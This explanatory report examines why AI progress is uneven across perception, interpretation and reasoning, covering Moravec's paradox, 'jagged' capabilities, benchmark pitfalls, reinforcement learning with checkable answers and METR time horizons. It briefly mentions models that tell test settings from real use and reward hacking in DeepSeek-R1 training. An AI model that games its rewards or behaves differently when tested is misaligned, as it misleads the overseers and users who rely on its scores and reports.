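# Uneven progress of AI in perception, interpretation and general reasoning

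## What is being compared and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems process data such as camera images, radar returns, X-rays and laboratory results, and they also answer questions that require argument and calculation. They have never improved at all of these tasks at the same rate. Since the 2010s, many people have expected AI to advance faster at reading sensor and clinical data than at general-purpose reasoning. The question here is whether the evidence still supports that expectation. The answer matters in practice because a doctor, driver or control-room operator who relies on an AI system's account of a situation needs to know which part is likely to be wrong.

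### Perception, interpretation and general reasoning

Perception means extracting the objects, positions, counts, shapes and changes present in an image, sound or sensor signal. Interpretation means saying what those features mean in context. General reasoning means drawing conclusions over several steps on many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

A single chest X-ray can require perception, interpretation and general reasoning. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and the X-ray shows a whitish patch low in the right lung. Identifying the patch, its size and its edges is perception. Reading it as pneumonia is interpretation, which also depends heavily on the fever, because fluid, a collapsed portion of lung or a tumour can look similar on the image. General reasoning is needed to work out which organism is the likely cause, whether the patient's kidneys can tolerate the usual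 antibiotic, how the illness will probably progress, and when to take a second X-ray, because a patch that fails to clear would again raise the possibility of a tumour.

The borders between perception, interpretation and reasoning are not sharp. An experienced radiologist seems to see pneumonia directly, while a student has to infer it. The division still matters for testing, because a wrong diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the system missed the patch on the image, misread it or made a reasoning error afterwards.

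Research on human operators uses a similar sequence. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, published the standard definition of situational awareness in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes its three levels as perceiving the elements of the environment within some span of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their likely future status. A pilot notices a falling altimeter and a ridge ahead, understands that the aircraft is too low for the terrain, and foresees a collision in about a minute. An error in perception tends to carry through to the later levels, even when the reasoning there is good. The first two levels correspond closely to perception and interpretation. Projection is one of several uses of general reasoning. Endsley's model treats choosing what to do as a separate step after awareness. In this report, an AI system's situational awareness means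 the account of a situation that it gives its users.

AI researchers also use the term for a model's knowledge of itself and of whether someone is testing it. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* mentions models that distinguish test settings from real use. This knowledge is separate from how well a system interprets a scan or a street scene.

### From Moravec's paradox to reasoning models

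By 1965 computer programs could prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled the shock of finding that the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. He had already written in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get machines to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

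Progress in image recognition reversed the impression around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had begun to run deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from examples, on graphics processors, and accuracy at recognising objects rose sharply. Developers then trained such networks on scans, speech and road scenes. The expectation that machine reading would advance faster than machine reasoning dates from those years.

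A second reversal began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The models then develop problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning to people, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025). Their visual ability improved less: the journalist Timothy Lee found that o1 sometimes solved a problem in words but failed the same problem as a diagram or photograph, according to Second Thoughts' *The Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*.

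AI systems from different periods handled different kinds of problems, so their record is not a single race between perception and reasoning in which the lead changed twice. The checkers programs of the 1960s reasoned within a single game, and the recognition networks of the 2010s each did one perceptual task. Recent models are the first that can each be tested on many problems of both kinds.

Moravec's paradox is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. Tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, get no attention because programmers solve them and move on. Tasks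 that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, attract little serious work. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, and a sample of those will show the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

Narayanan doubts Moravec's explanation too. Moravec held that evolution had refined the senses and movement over a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seemed hard because people had not mastered it. In what he calls speculation, Narayanan replies that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without the older sensory and motor abilities beneath it. He points out that symbolic planners of the 1970s such as STRIPS, which Moravec admired, worked only in narrow domains with fully specified rules.

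The point about sampling seems right, and it applies equally to newer, opposite claims that reasoning is ahead of perception. Anyone who collects clock faces that a model misreads and olympiad problems that it solves will reach that conclusion. For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose the tasks before they see the results.

### "Jagged" capabilities

The usual word for such unevenness is "jagged". In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced it to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who had run a field experiment with knowledge workers. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was a model that could solve complex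 mathematics problems but could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

Official and scientific reports now use the word too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses "jagged intelligence" to describe how AI earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on one test of reading analogue clocks succeeded about half the time. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a large expert review, also describes performance as "jagged", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the review's examples of simple failures. Counting is perception under the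 definition above, and reasoning about space depends on perception.

Everybody has strengths and weaknesses, but in people one skill often predicts ability at similar skills. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this inference fails for current AI. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines jaggedness relative to human abilities. Under this definition, a model is smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a human population, or if it is better or worse than people by the same margin at everything.

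People disagree about whether the unevenness will last, and whether it matters if it does. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that capabilities would stay extremely uneven. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, discusses a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI keeps its relative weak spots but grows until even these exceed human ability. Mollick responds that a system works only as well as its worst component, so one persistent weakness can hold back a whole job. This argument applies especially to situational awareness, where later steps depend on earlier ones. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) adds that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this affects how capable they think it is and how fast they think it is improving.

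### Level and rate

How good a system is and how fast it is improving are separate quantities. A worked example from Morris and colleagues, who are at Google DeepMind, shows how far they can come apart. They express a model's score as its distance from the human average, in units of the human spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ the human mean and σ the human standard deviation. The result is limited to a range, for instance −3 to 3, so that one very large lead cannot dominate the rest. The formula is then applied to two Google models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

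| Test | Human mean (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual reasoning | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Both models are stronger in mathematics than on the visual puzzles, but the newer model improved more on the puzzles, gaining about 1.5 standard deviations there and 0.3 in mathematics. The table therefore supports both the claim that AI is better at mathematics and the claim that it is improving faster at visual problems. Morris and colleagues also compute a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which falls from 1.50 to 0.91 because the weaker areas gained on the stronger ones.

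The figures are meant to illustrate the method and should be read only as that. Newer models have since outperformed both of the models compared. The contest has 15 problems, so a perfect paper gives a z-score of only 2.5, and the older model had little room left to improve. Some of the apparent slowness in mathematics therefore comes from the test itself. ARC-AGI-1 does not isolate perception either, because the model has to work out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, which is reasoning about visual material.

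### The comparison group

The two human averages in the table come from different groups. Morris and colleagues treat the contest average as an expert one because strong mathematics students take AIME, while the puzzle average represents people more generally. The lead in mathematics would look much larger against ordinary adults, few of whom could solve many contest problems.

Whether to compare a system with the average person or an expert depends on the task. Most adults can count the cups on a table almost without error, so the average person is the natural standard for everyday perception. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so outperforming them does not make a system useful to a hospital, and the standard there is a radiologist. Comparisons between abilities can mislead when they use a different standard for each. A model may seem poor at seeing because it miscounts cups and brilliant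 at reasoning because it outscores students, even though the two abilities were not measured on the same scale.

Tools complicate the comparison further. The method compares a model alone to unaided people, although in practice both have calculators and search engines. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system, including its tools, could have a different profile from the model alone.

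### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Many disagreements about whether "AI" can read images arise because people use the word for two kinds of system. Developers train a narrow system to do one task, such as finding cancers on mammograms, using examples of that task. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and has many uses, including chatbots. One that accepts both images and text is called a vision-language model.

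In December 2025, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that general-purpose models were superhuman at differential diagnosis, the weighing of possible causes for a set of symptoms, but not good enough at reading medical images to replace doctors. He gave no measurements for either claim. Even if both were correct, they would not show how well a narrow system trained on hundreds of thousands of scans performs.

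The expectation that perception advances faster could mean that specialised image-reading systems improve at their task faster than general-purpose models improve at reasoning, which compares different systems. It could also mean that a single general-purpose model improves faster at perception than at reasoning. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. The difference matters to users because a hospital can buy a specialised system for one kind of scan, whereas a person who sends a chatbot a photo of a rash depends on the general-purpose model's perception.

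### What a benchmark score counts

Most measurements of AI's level of ability and rate of progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers. A higher score usually reflects some real improvement, but other factors can also raise it, several of which Mitchell describes in The Yale Review. If the test items or similar ones were in the training data, the test measures memory. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did very well on programming problems from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

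Accuracy scores can also hide how easily a model fails when a problem changes slightly. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful because changing a problem helps show whether a model's procedure carries over or fits only familiar wording. Benchmark questions can also be faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2 per cent in one mathematics benchmark to 42 per cent in another.

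Image benchmarks can also count an error of interpretation as skill if the test images share a misleading pattern with the training images. Mitchell illustrates this with a narrow system from 2018, a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to answer "malignant" if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside the malignant lesions in the training images but not beside the benign ones. The ruler was in the picture, so the network's error was in interpretation, not perception.

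## Reasons to expect uneven progress

The network that treated rulers as a sign of cancer learned from labelled photographs, a method called supervised learning, as did most successful image-reading systems of the 2010s. The network receives an image and gives a probability for each possible label. A training program measures the error between those probabilities and the label a person gave the image, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to slightly reduce the error on that image. After many thousands of images, the network usually does well on new images of the same kind too.

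### The case for perception first

Image reading suits this procedure. Hospitals hold large archives of scans, many with a written report from which researchers can take a label. Each image maps to one entry in a known list of findings, and the program can score each answer immediately. Treatment planning suits it less well because the possible plans are practically endless, few records show which plan would have been best, and the result may take years to appear.

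In *What can machine learning do* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight criteria for tasks that suited the machine learning of the time. A suitable task mapped well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, had large datasets of examples and gave clear feedback. It also did not require long chains of reasoning that drew on common sense or varied background knowledge. Much of their evidence came from perception. Error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, had fallen from more than 30 per cent in 2010 to less than 3 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent for people on similar data.

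The labels also limit what a network can learn. A network trained on doctors' opinions may learn the doctors' mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described how to avoid this for skin cancer. A biopsy shows whether a lesion was malignant, so a network trained on biopsy results can become more accurate than the doctors. They listed psychiatric diagnosis among the fields where such independent answers are hard to obtain. The argument from labelled data is therefore strongest for kinds of interpretation where a later test settles the answer.

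The best-known version of this expectation is the one-second rule. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng, who led the AI team at the Chinese company Baidu, told business readers that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. People often repeat the rule without his condition that the system needs a huge number of examples. A program that tags photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

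Ng's rule of thumb was reasonable for the supervised learning of 2016, but it describes current general-purpose models less well. They solve olympiad problems that take people hours, which the rule allowed but gave no reason to expect. They also misread clock faces that most adults read at a glance, though Ng could fairly reply that a narrow system trained on enough labelled clocks would read them well.

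In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted as an exception that machines had mastered Go and chess, even though both games require long deliberation. They attributed this to a computer's ability to simulate the games quickly and with perfect accuracy, which lets it produce millions of correctly labelled examples for itself. Long reasoning was apparently not an obstacle where feedback was easy to generate, but most real tasks have no perfect simulator.

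Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, contrasted System 1 tasks, which people do intuitively and unconsciously, with System 2 tasks such as planning and reasoning, which they do consciously. In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, he argued that past progress had been mostly in perception and other System 1 tasks. His slides for a workshop at the same conference, *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), put "Current DL" (deep learning) beside System 1 and "Future DL" beside System 2. He thought that new methods were already opening the way to System 2 tasks, so he was describing which abilities would come first rather than a permanent limit.

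Brynjolfsson (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that machine learning was superhuman at many tasks that map inputs to outputs, including diagnosis from medical data. He said people outperformed machines at most other tasks and would almost surely continue to do so for decades. He named creativity, interpersonal skills and physical dexterity as human strengths, but not mathematics, where such a forecast would have failed within six years.

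Also in 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the field's practice of measuring success by skill at particular tasks. Such skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so developers with unlimited training data can raise it as far as they like without making a system better at handling anything new. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test it. On this view, the image-recognition results of the 2010s showed that developers had used training data to produce skill at recognition, and were little evidence of how systems would perform on unfamiliar images. The same objection applies to a model that has practised on an enormous number of mathematics problems. Chollet's distinction concerns how far success in perception or reasoning will carry over to new tasks, and does not favour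 either one.

### Solving and checking

Supervised learning transfers poorly to reasoning because a label gives only the answer, and the hard part is working it out. Developers can pay people to write out full solutions for a model to imitate, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues against relying on this because written solutions are expensive to collect in quantity and a model that copies human reasoning can't easily find better methods.

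Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 may take several minutes, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Preparation can make checking easier. Once a coding website has test cases for a problem, it can grade any number of programs. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps in checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", although checking a less famous name would still take some work.

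Wei's claim seems right in direction, but "law" is a strong word for a proportionality that has not been measured. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made a similar claim in 2017, that even creative tasks would become automatable where the goal was well specified and a program could evaluate the solutions. They cited software that had designed a heat exchanger. Mathematics with definite answers and programming with tests meet these conditions. Much medical interpretation does not, because checking whether a shadow is a tumour may require a biopsy, a second scan months later or another radiologist, whose opinion may also be wrong.

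### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

When answers are easy to check, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. They start with an ordinary language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote, which Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes as a type of imitation. They then give the model problems to solve and reward it for some of its attempts, which makes it more likely to repeat what earned the reward.

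DeepSeek published its procedure for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt by fixed rules. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
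3. The program calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less so. Two further terms limit how far a single update can go and how far the model can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

Each step covered 32 questions, and the training ran for 10,400 steps. The comparison in the third step gives a number called the group-relative advantage:

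A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from all rewards in its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an attempt receives 1 if its answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two successful lines of reasoning more likely and the six failed ones slightly less likely. The exact values depend on the convention for computing the standard deviation (*OR Else*, 2026). Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations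 gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programmers add a small constant to the denominator so that the formula doesn't divide zero by zero.) *RePO* (2025) describes these zero advantages as a limitation of the method on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. In a mixed group, the rarer outcome receives the advantage that is larger in absolute value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, notes that dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts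 succeed or nearly all fail.

The zero in the first row limits what this training can do. The training strengthens methods that a model already finds occasionally, but a model learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will produce at least one success in about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts, and in about 15 per cent of groups of sixteen. Developers therefore needed a fairly capable language model before the method could work, which helps explain why reasoning models arrived after years of work on text prediction.

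The effect was large on problems within the model's reach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both of the later figures exceed the average for human contestants. The model's attempts also grew longer, and it began to go back over its steps without having been given examples of doing so. These are DeepSeek's own measurements on an old model and a single contest, but they are fairly direct evidence that scoring final answers can be enough to improve the reasoning that leads to them.

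DeepSeek's experience outside mathematics and code supports the link between progress and how easily answers can be checked. A model it trained only on reasoning tasks was limited at writing and answering open questions. To train a later model, DeepSeek-R1, on such tasks, the company used reward models, which are networks that estimate how good an answer is. It added this training only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to give answers that score well without being good. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards could make capability profiles more uneven because it pushes models towards specific goals, but they did not test this.

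### How a vision encoder loses detail

Perception could also lag because of a weakness in how general-purpose models receive images. A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), and a language part, which processes those vectors together with the words of the question. In a common design, the software resizes the image to a fixed square and cuts it into patches of, for example, 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes one vector, also called a token, and the encoder's layers exchange information between patches. An image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 tokens. The language part may receive fewer tokens. For example, the experimental models in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) received 576 for every image.

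Resizing a chest X-ray can remove fine detail. Suppose the film is 350 mm wide and the software reduces it to 448 pixels across. Each pixel then covers 0.78 mm, so a nodule 5 mm across measures about 6 pixels, compared with about 36 in an original 2,500 pixels wide. A 14-pixel patch of the reduced image is nearly 11 mm wide. The nodule fills about a sixth of the patch's area if it falls entirely inside one, but is split among four patches if it lies on a corner.

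The vector for a patch can contain hundreds of numbers, enough in principle to record a faint 6-pixel spot and its position. Whether it does depends on what the encoder's training rewarded.

Many encoders descend from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's training program takes a large batch of captioned images and adjusts the network until the vector for each image is closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for the other captions. If the caption is "children playing on a beach", the encoder must capture the children, the sand and the sea. Recording that there are seven children, or that the smallest one stands to the left of a bucket, does not improve the match unless another caption in the batch makes those details relevant. *From Perception to Cognition* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vision-language models, attributes poor recognition of fine detail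 and weak localisation to this matching of whole images to whole texts. It also attributes weaker performance on structured material, such as charts and geometry problems, to the lack of such material in CLIP's training data.

The loss is harder to repair because most such models encode the image before the question can influence the result, and do not return to the image while they reason, as Zhou and colleagues describe. A person asked about a small mark in the corner can look at the corner again, but such a model has to work from the tokens it already has. If two different images produce the same tokens, the model cannot tell them apart by reasoning, and its language component will tend to fill the gap with whatever is usual in such pictures. The resulting description can be fluent and consistent but include an object that isn't in the image.

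### What higher resolution and cropping change

Doubling the width of the resized X-ray to 896 pixels makes the nodule about 13 pixels across. It also quadruples the number of patches, to 4,096, and if every token interacts with every other, the number of pairs rises sixteenfold. Higher resolution therefore takes considerably more computation, and most of the additional tokens cover parts of the film where nothing is wrong.

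Cropping uses the tokens more selectively. A 448-pixel square cut from the 2,500-pixel original covers about 63 mm of the chest and keeps the nodule at its full 36 pixels. But the system must choose where to crop, and if the reduced image shows no sign of the nodule, it has no reason to crop there. Covering the whole film avoids this problem but takes about 36 squares if the film is square, and an object on a border may appear in two squares or be split between them, which is especially awkward for counting.

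Developers have also combined approaches. Among the systems that Zhou and colleagues review, Mini-Gemini uses coarse tokens from a CLIP encoder to retrieve finer features of the same image regions from a second, high-resolution encoder. Others combine CLIP with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions and preserves more of their geometry and texture. Zhou and colleagues report gains on small objects and precise positions, but warn that fixed combinations can favor one task at the expense of another. They want models to decide during their reasoning when and where to look again.

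Higher image resolution helps a model only when its errors come from missing detail. If an encoder's training never required it to represent the number of objects in an image, sharper images will not make it do so. Higher resolution also does not help a model that detects a nodule but misclassifies it as a blood vessel, because that is an error of interpretation.

### Where the explanations fall short

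Much of perception is as easy to score as arithmetic, so the reversal after 2024 can't be explained simply by reasoning having checkable answers and perception lacking them. A program can compare a model's count of cups with the true count. It can also score the box a model draws around an object by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels out of 120 and score 0.67. This score gives partial credit, whereas mathematics answers are usually marked only right or wrong. If automatic scoring were all that mattered, counting and locating should have improved as fast as algebra.

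The limits of the training method may explain part of the difference. Where the tokens don't contain the number of cups, the model can only guess. If it guesses among three plausible numbers, about a third of its attempts will be right by luck, and training will reinforce them even though they contain no better way of counting. Over many images, the effects of these lucky guesses cancel out. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so flawed reasoning rarely produces the correct one, and a reward is much better evidence of sound reasoning. This explanation fails if training also adjusts the encoder, because the encoder could then learn to keep the information that counting needs.

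Reasoning in writing may also help with some tasks more than others. A long calculation can be written out in steps, each building on the ones before it. Seeing whether two lines cross has few useful intermediate steps, and describing the picture at greater length adds no information about it. Counting is somewhere in between, since a model could list the objects one by one if it can tell them apart.

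Developers may simply have worked harder on mathematics and code than on perception. Programming earns money, contest results attract attention, and both fields have large collections of problems and tests. If perception lags because fewer people have trained general-purpose models on it, the gap could close quickly once a company puts more effort into it.

The labelled-data argument explains why a narrow system can excel at reading mammograms, but it explains little about a general-purpose model that learned mainly from text and captioned pictures and has seen relatively few expertly labelled scans. The argument is also less specific to perception than it looked in 2016. Labelled images and checkable mathematics problems both provide reliable feedback that is easy to obtain during training, and progress has been fast in both areas. Much of the apparent difference in progress between perception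 and reasoning may be due to where such feedback was available at the time and which kind of system could use it.

### What each explanation predicts

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about particular tests.

| Explanation | Expected results | Results that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled data and fast feedback | Narrow systems do well where large, reliable sets of labelled images exist, and worse on rare conditions or images from unfamiliar equipment | Narrow systems stay weak despite plentiful, reliable labels |
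| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | The fastest gains come in mathematics and code, with slower gains where experts must judge the answer; counting improves once developers train on it | Miscounting persists after heavy training with automatic scoring |
| Loss of detail in the vision encoder | Errors increase as objects become smaller or more crowded; crops reduce them, and an accurate written description removes most of them | Models fail as often on large, clear objects, or do no better with the description than with the image |
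| Developers' priorities | A neglected ability improves sharply when a company makes it a target, with no change in the model's design | The ability lags for years despite sustained investment |

Comparing a new model with its predecessor seldom shows what caused a change in performance, because the developer may have changed the encoder, the training data and the reinforcement learning together. Experiments that vary one part at a time are more informative. Those by Han and colleagues suggest that perception depends more on the encoder and on training with images, while visual reasoning depends more on the text the model was trained on.

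Varying how long a model reasons about the same image is another way to distinguish between the explanations. Longer reasoning should reduce errors that come from weak reasoning, but it should help very little if the encoder has discarded the necessary detail, unless the model can re-examine the original image more closely.

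## Benchmark results over time in perception and in reasoning

Comparing rates of progress in perception and reasoning requires a unit that applies to both. Percentages are a poor choice, because a ten-point gain on a counting test may be a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a mathematics contest. In July 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which uses the time people need for a task.

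### Human working time as a unit

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, and describes the relationship with a logistic curve:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t the time a person needs for the task, h the model's horizon, β the slope of the curve and c the probability of guessing the answer. If guessing is impossible, the model succeeds on half of tasks as long as its horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 for a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own software tasks.

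Suppose a model completes 70 per cent of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, with a slope of 0.6 and no guessing. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.41, the number of doublings between 10 minutes and the horizon. The horizon is therefore 10 × 2^1.41, or about 27 minutes, and the same curve predicts 33 per cent success on one-hour tasks. If the tasks were multiple-choice questions with four options, some of the successes would be lucky guesses, and the horizon would be 16 minutes.

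The result depends heavily on the slope. METR estimated it where results were available for single tasks or for several levels of difficulty, and otherwise assumed 0.6. In the example, a true slope of 0.3 would put the horizon at 71 minutes, and a slope of 1.2 would put it at 16. METR checked the assumed value on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose real slope is much steeper than 0.6. Because OpenAI's o4-mini had a high score, the assumed slope gave it a far longer horizon than the detailed data supported.

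Some of the human times are also rough estimates. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, timed himself on a sample of questions from one mathematics benchmark and based the times for programming problems on his own practice for job interviews. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, and it puts more trust in the overall pattern.

### Growth in different domains

The study covered nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a desktop or a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate.

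Computer use is the closest the study comes to comparing perception with reasoning in general-purpose models. Horizons on these tasks are much shorter than on reasoning tasks but have grown at a similar rate. Part of the weakness seems to be perceptual, because models often fail to locate buttons on the screen. OSWorld is a benchmark in which models work from pictures of the screen. Its developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 per cent of them, often after the model had planned the right steps. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text, so perception can't be the whole explanation.

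The horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software grew most slowly, doubling in about 20 months. A horizon that doubles every 4 months would grow 32-fold in that time. METR had to estimate Tesla's horizon differently, using the average distance between disengagements, when the driver has to take over. It got this distance from a website that collects owners' data and converted it to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the result by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If failures come at a constant rate and average one every 100 minutes, the car has an even chance of driving 69 minutes without one.

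The driving result is weak evidence about perception. A car also has to predict what others will do and control its movement, and owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work well. METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to check this.

### Why the measure failed for video

Models did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones, so video length seems to be a poor time-based measure of perception. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this would not mean that the model could do any visual task that takes a person 16 hours.

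One possible reason is that long videos contain much irrelevant material. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which segments of each video contain the answer. Even the length of the relevant segments had little effect on the success rate, which changed by −0.9 percentage points with each doubling (95 per cent confidence interval −2.1 to +0.3).

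METR's explanation is that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. A longer computer program usually has more parts, and one mistake can ruin the result, so the chance of success falls. But a question about a two-hour film may depend on only two or three moments, which a person with a video player can skip to.

The same problem affects most perception. A clock face becomes harder to read when the hands are thin or the dial is distorted, and a crowd becomes harder to count when people overlap. These changes may add only seconds to the time a person needs, but they may also cause a model to fail, even one that can finish a programming task lasting hours. Time horizons suit work made of many dependent steps, so they can track reasoning much better than they can track perception.

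### Software and computer use since 2025

AI models' time horizons on software tasks have grown beyond what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. These figures cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

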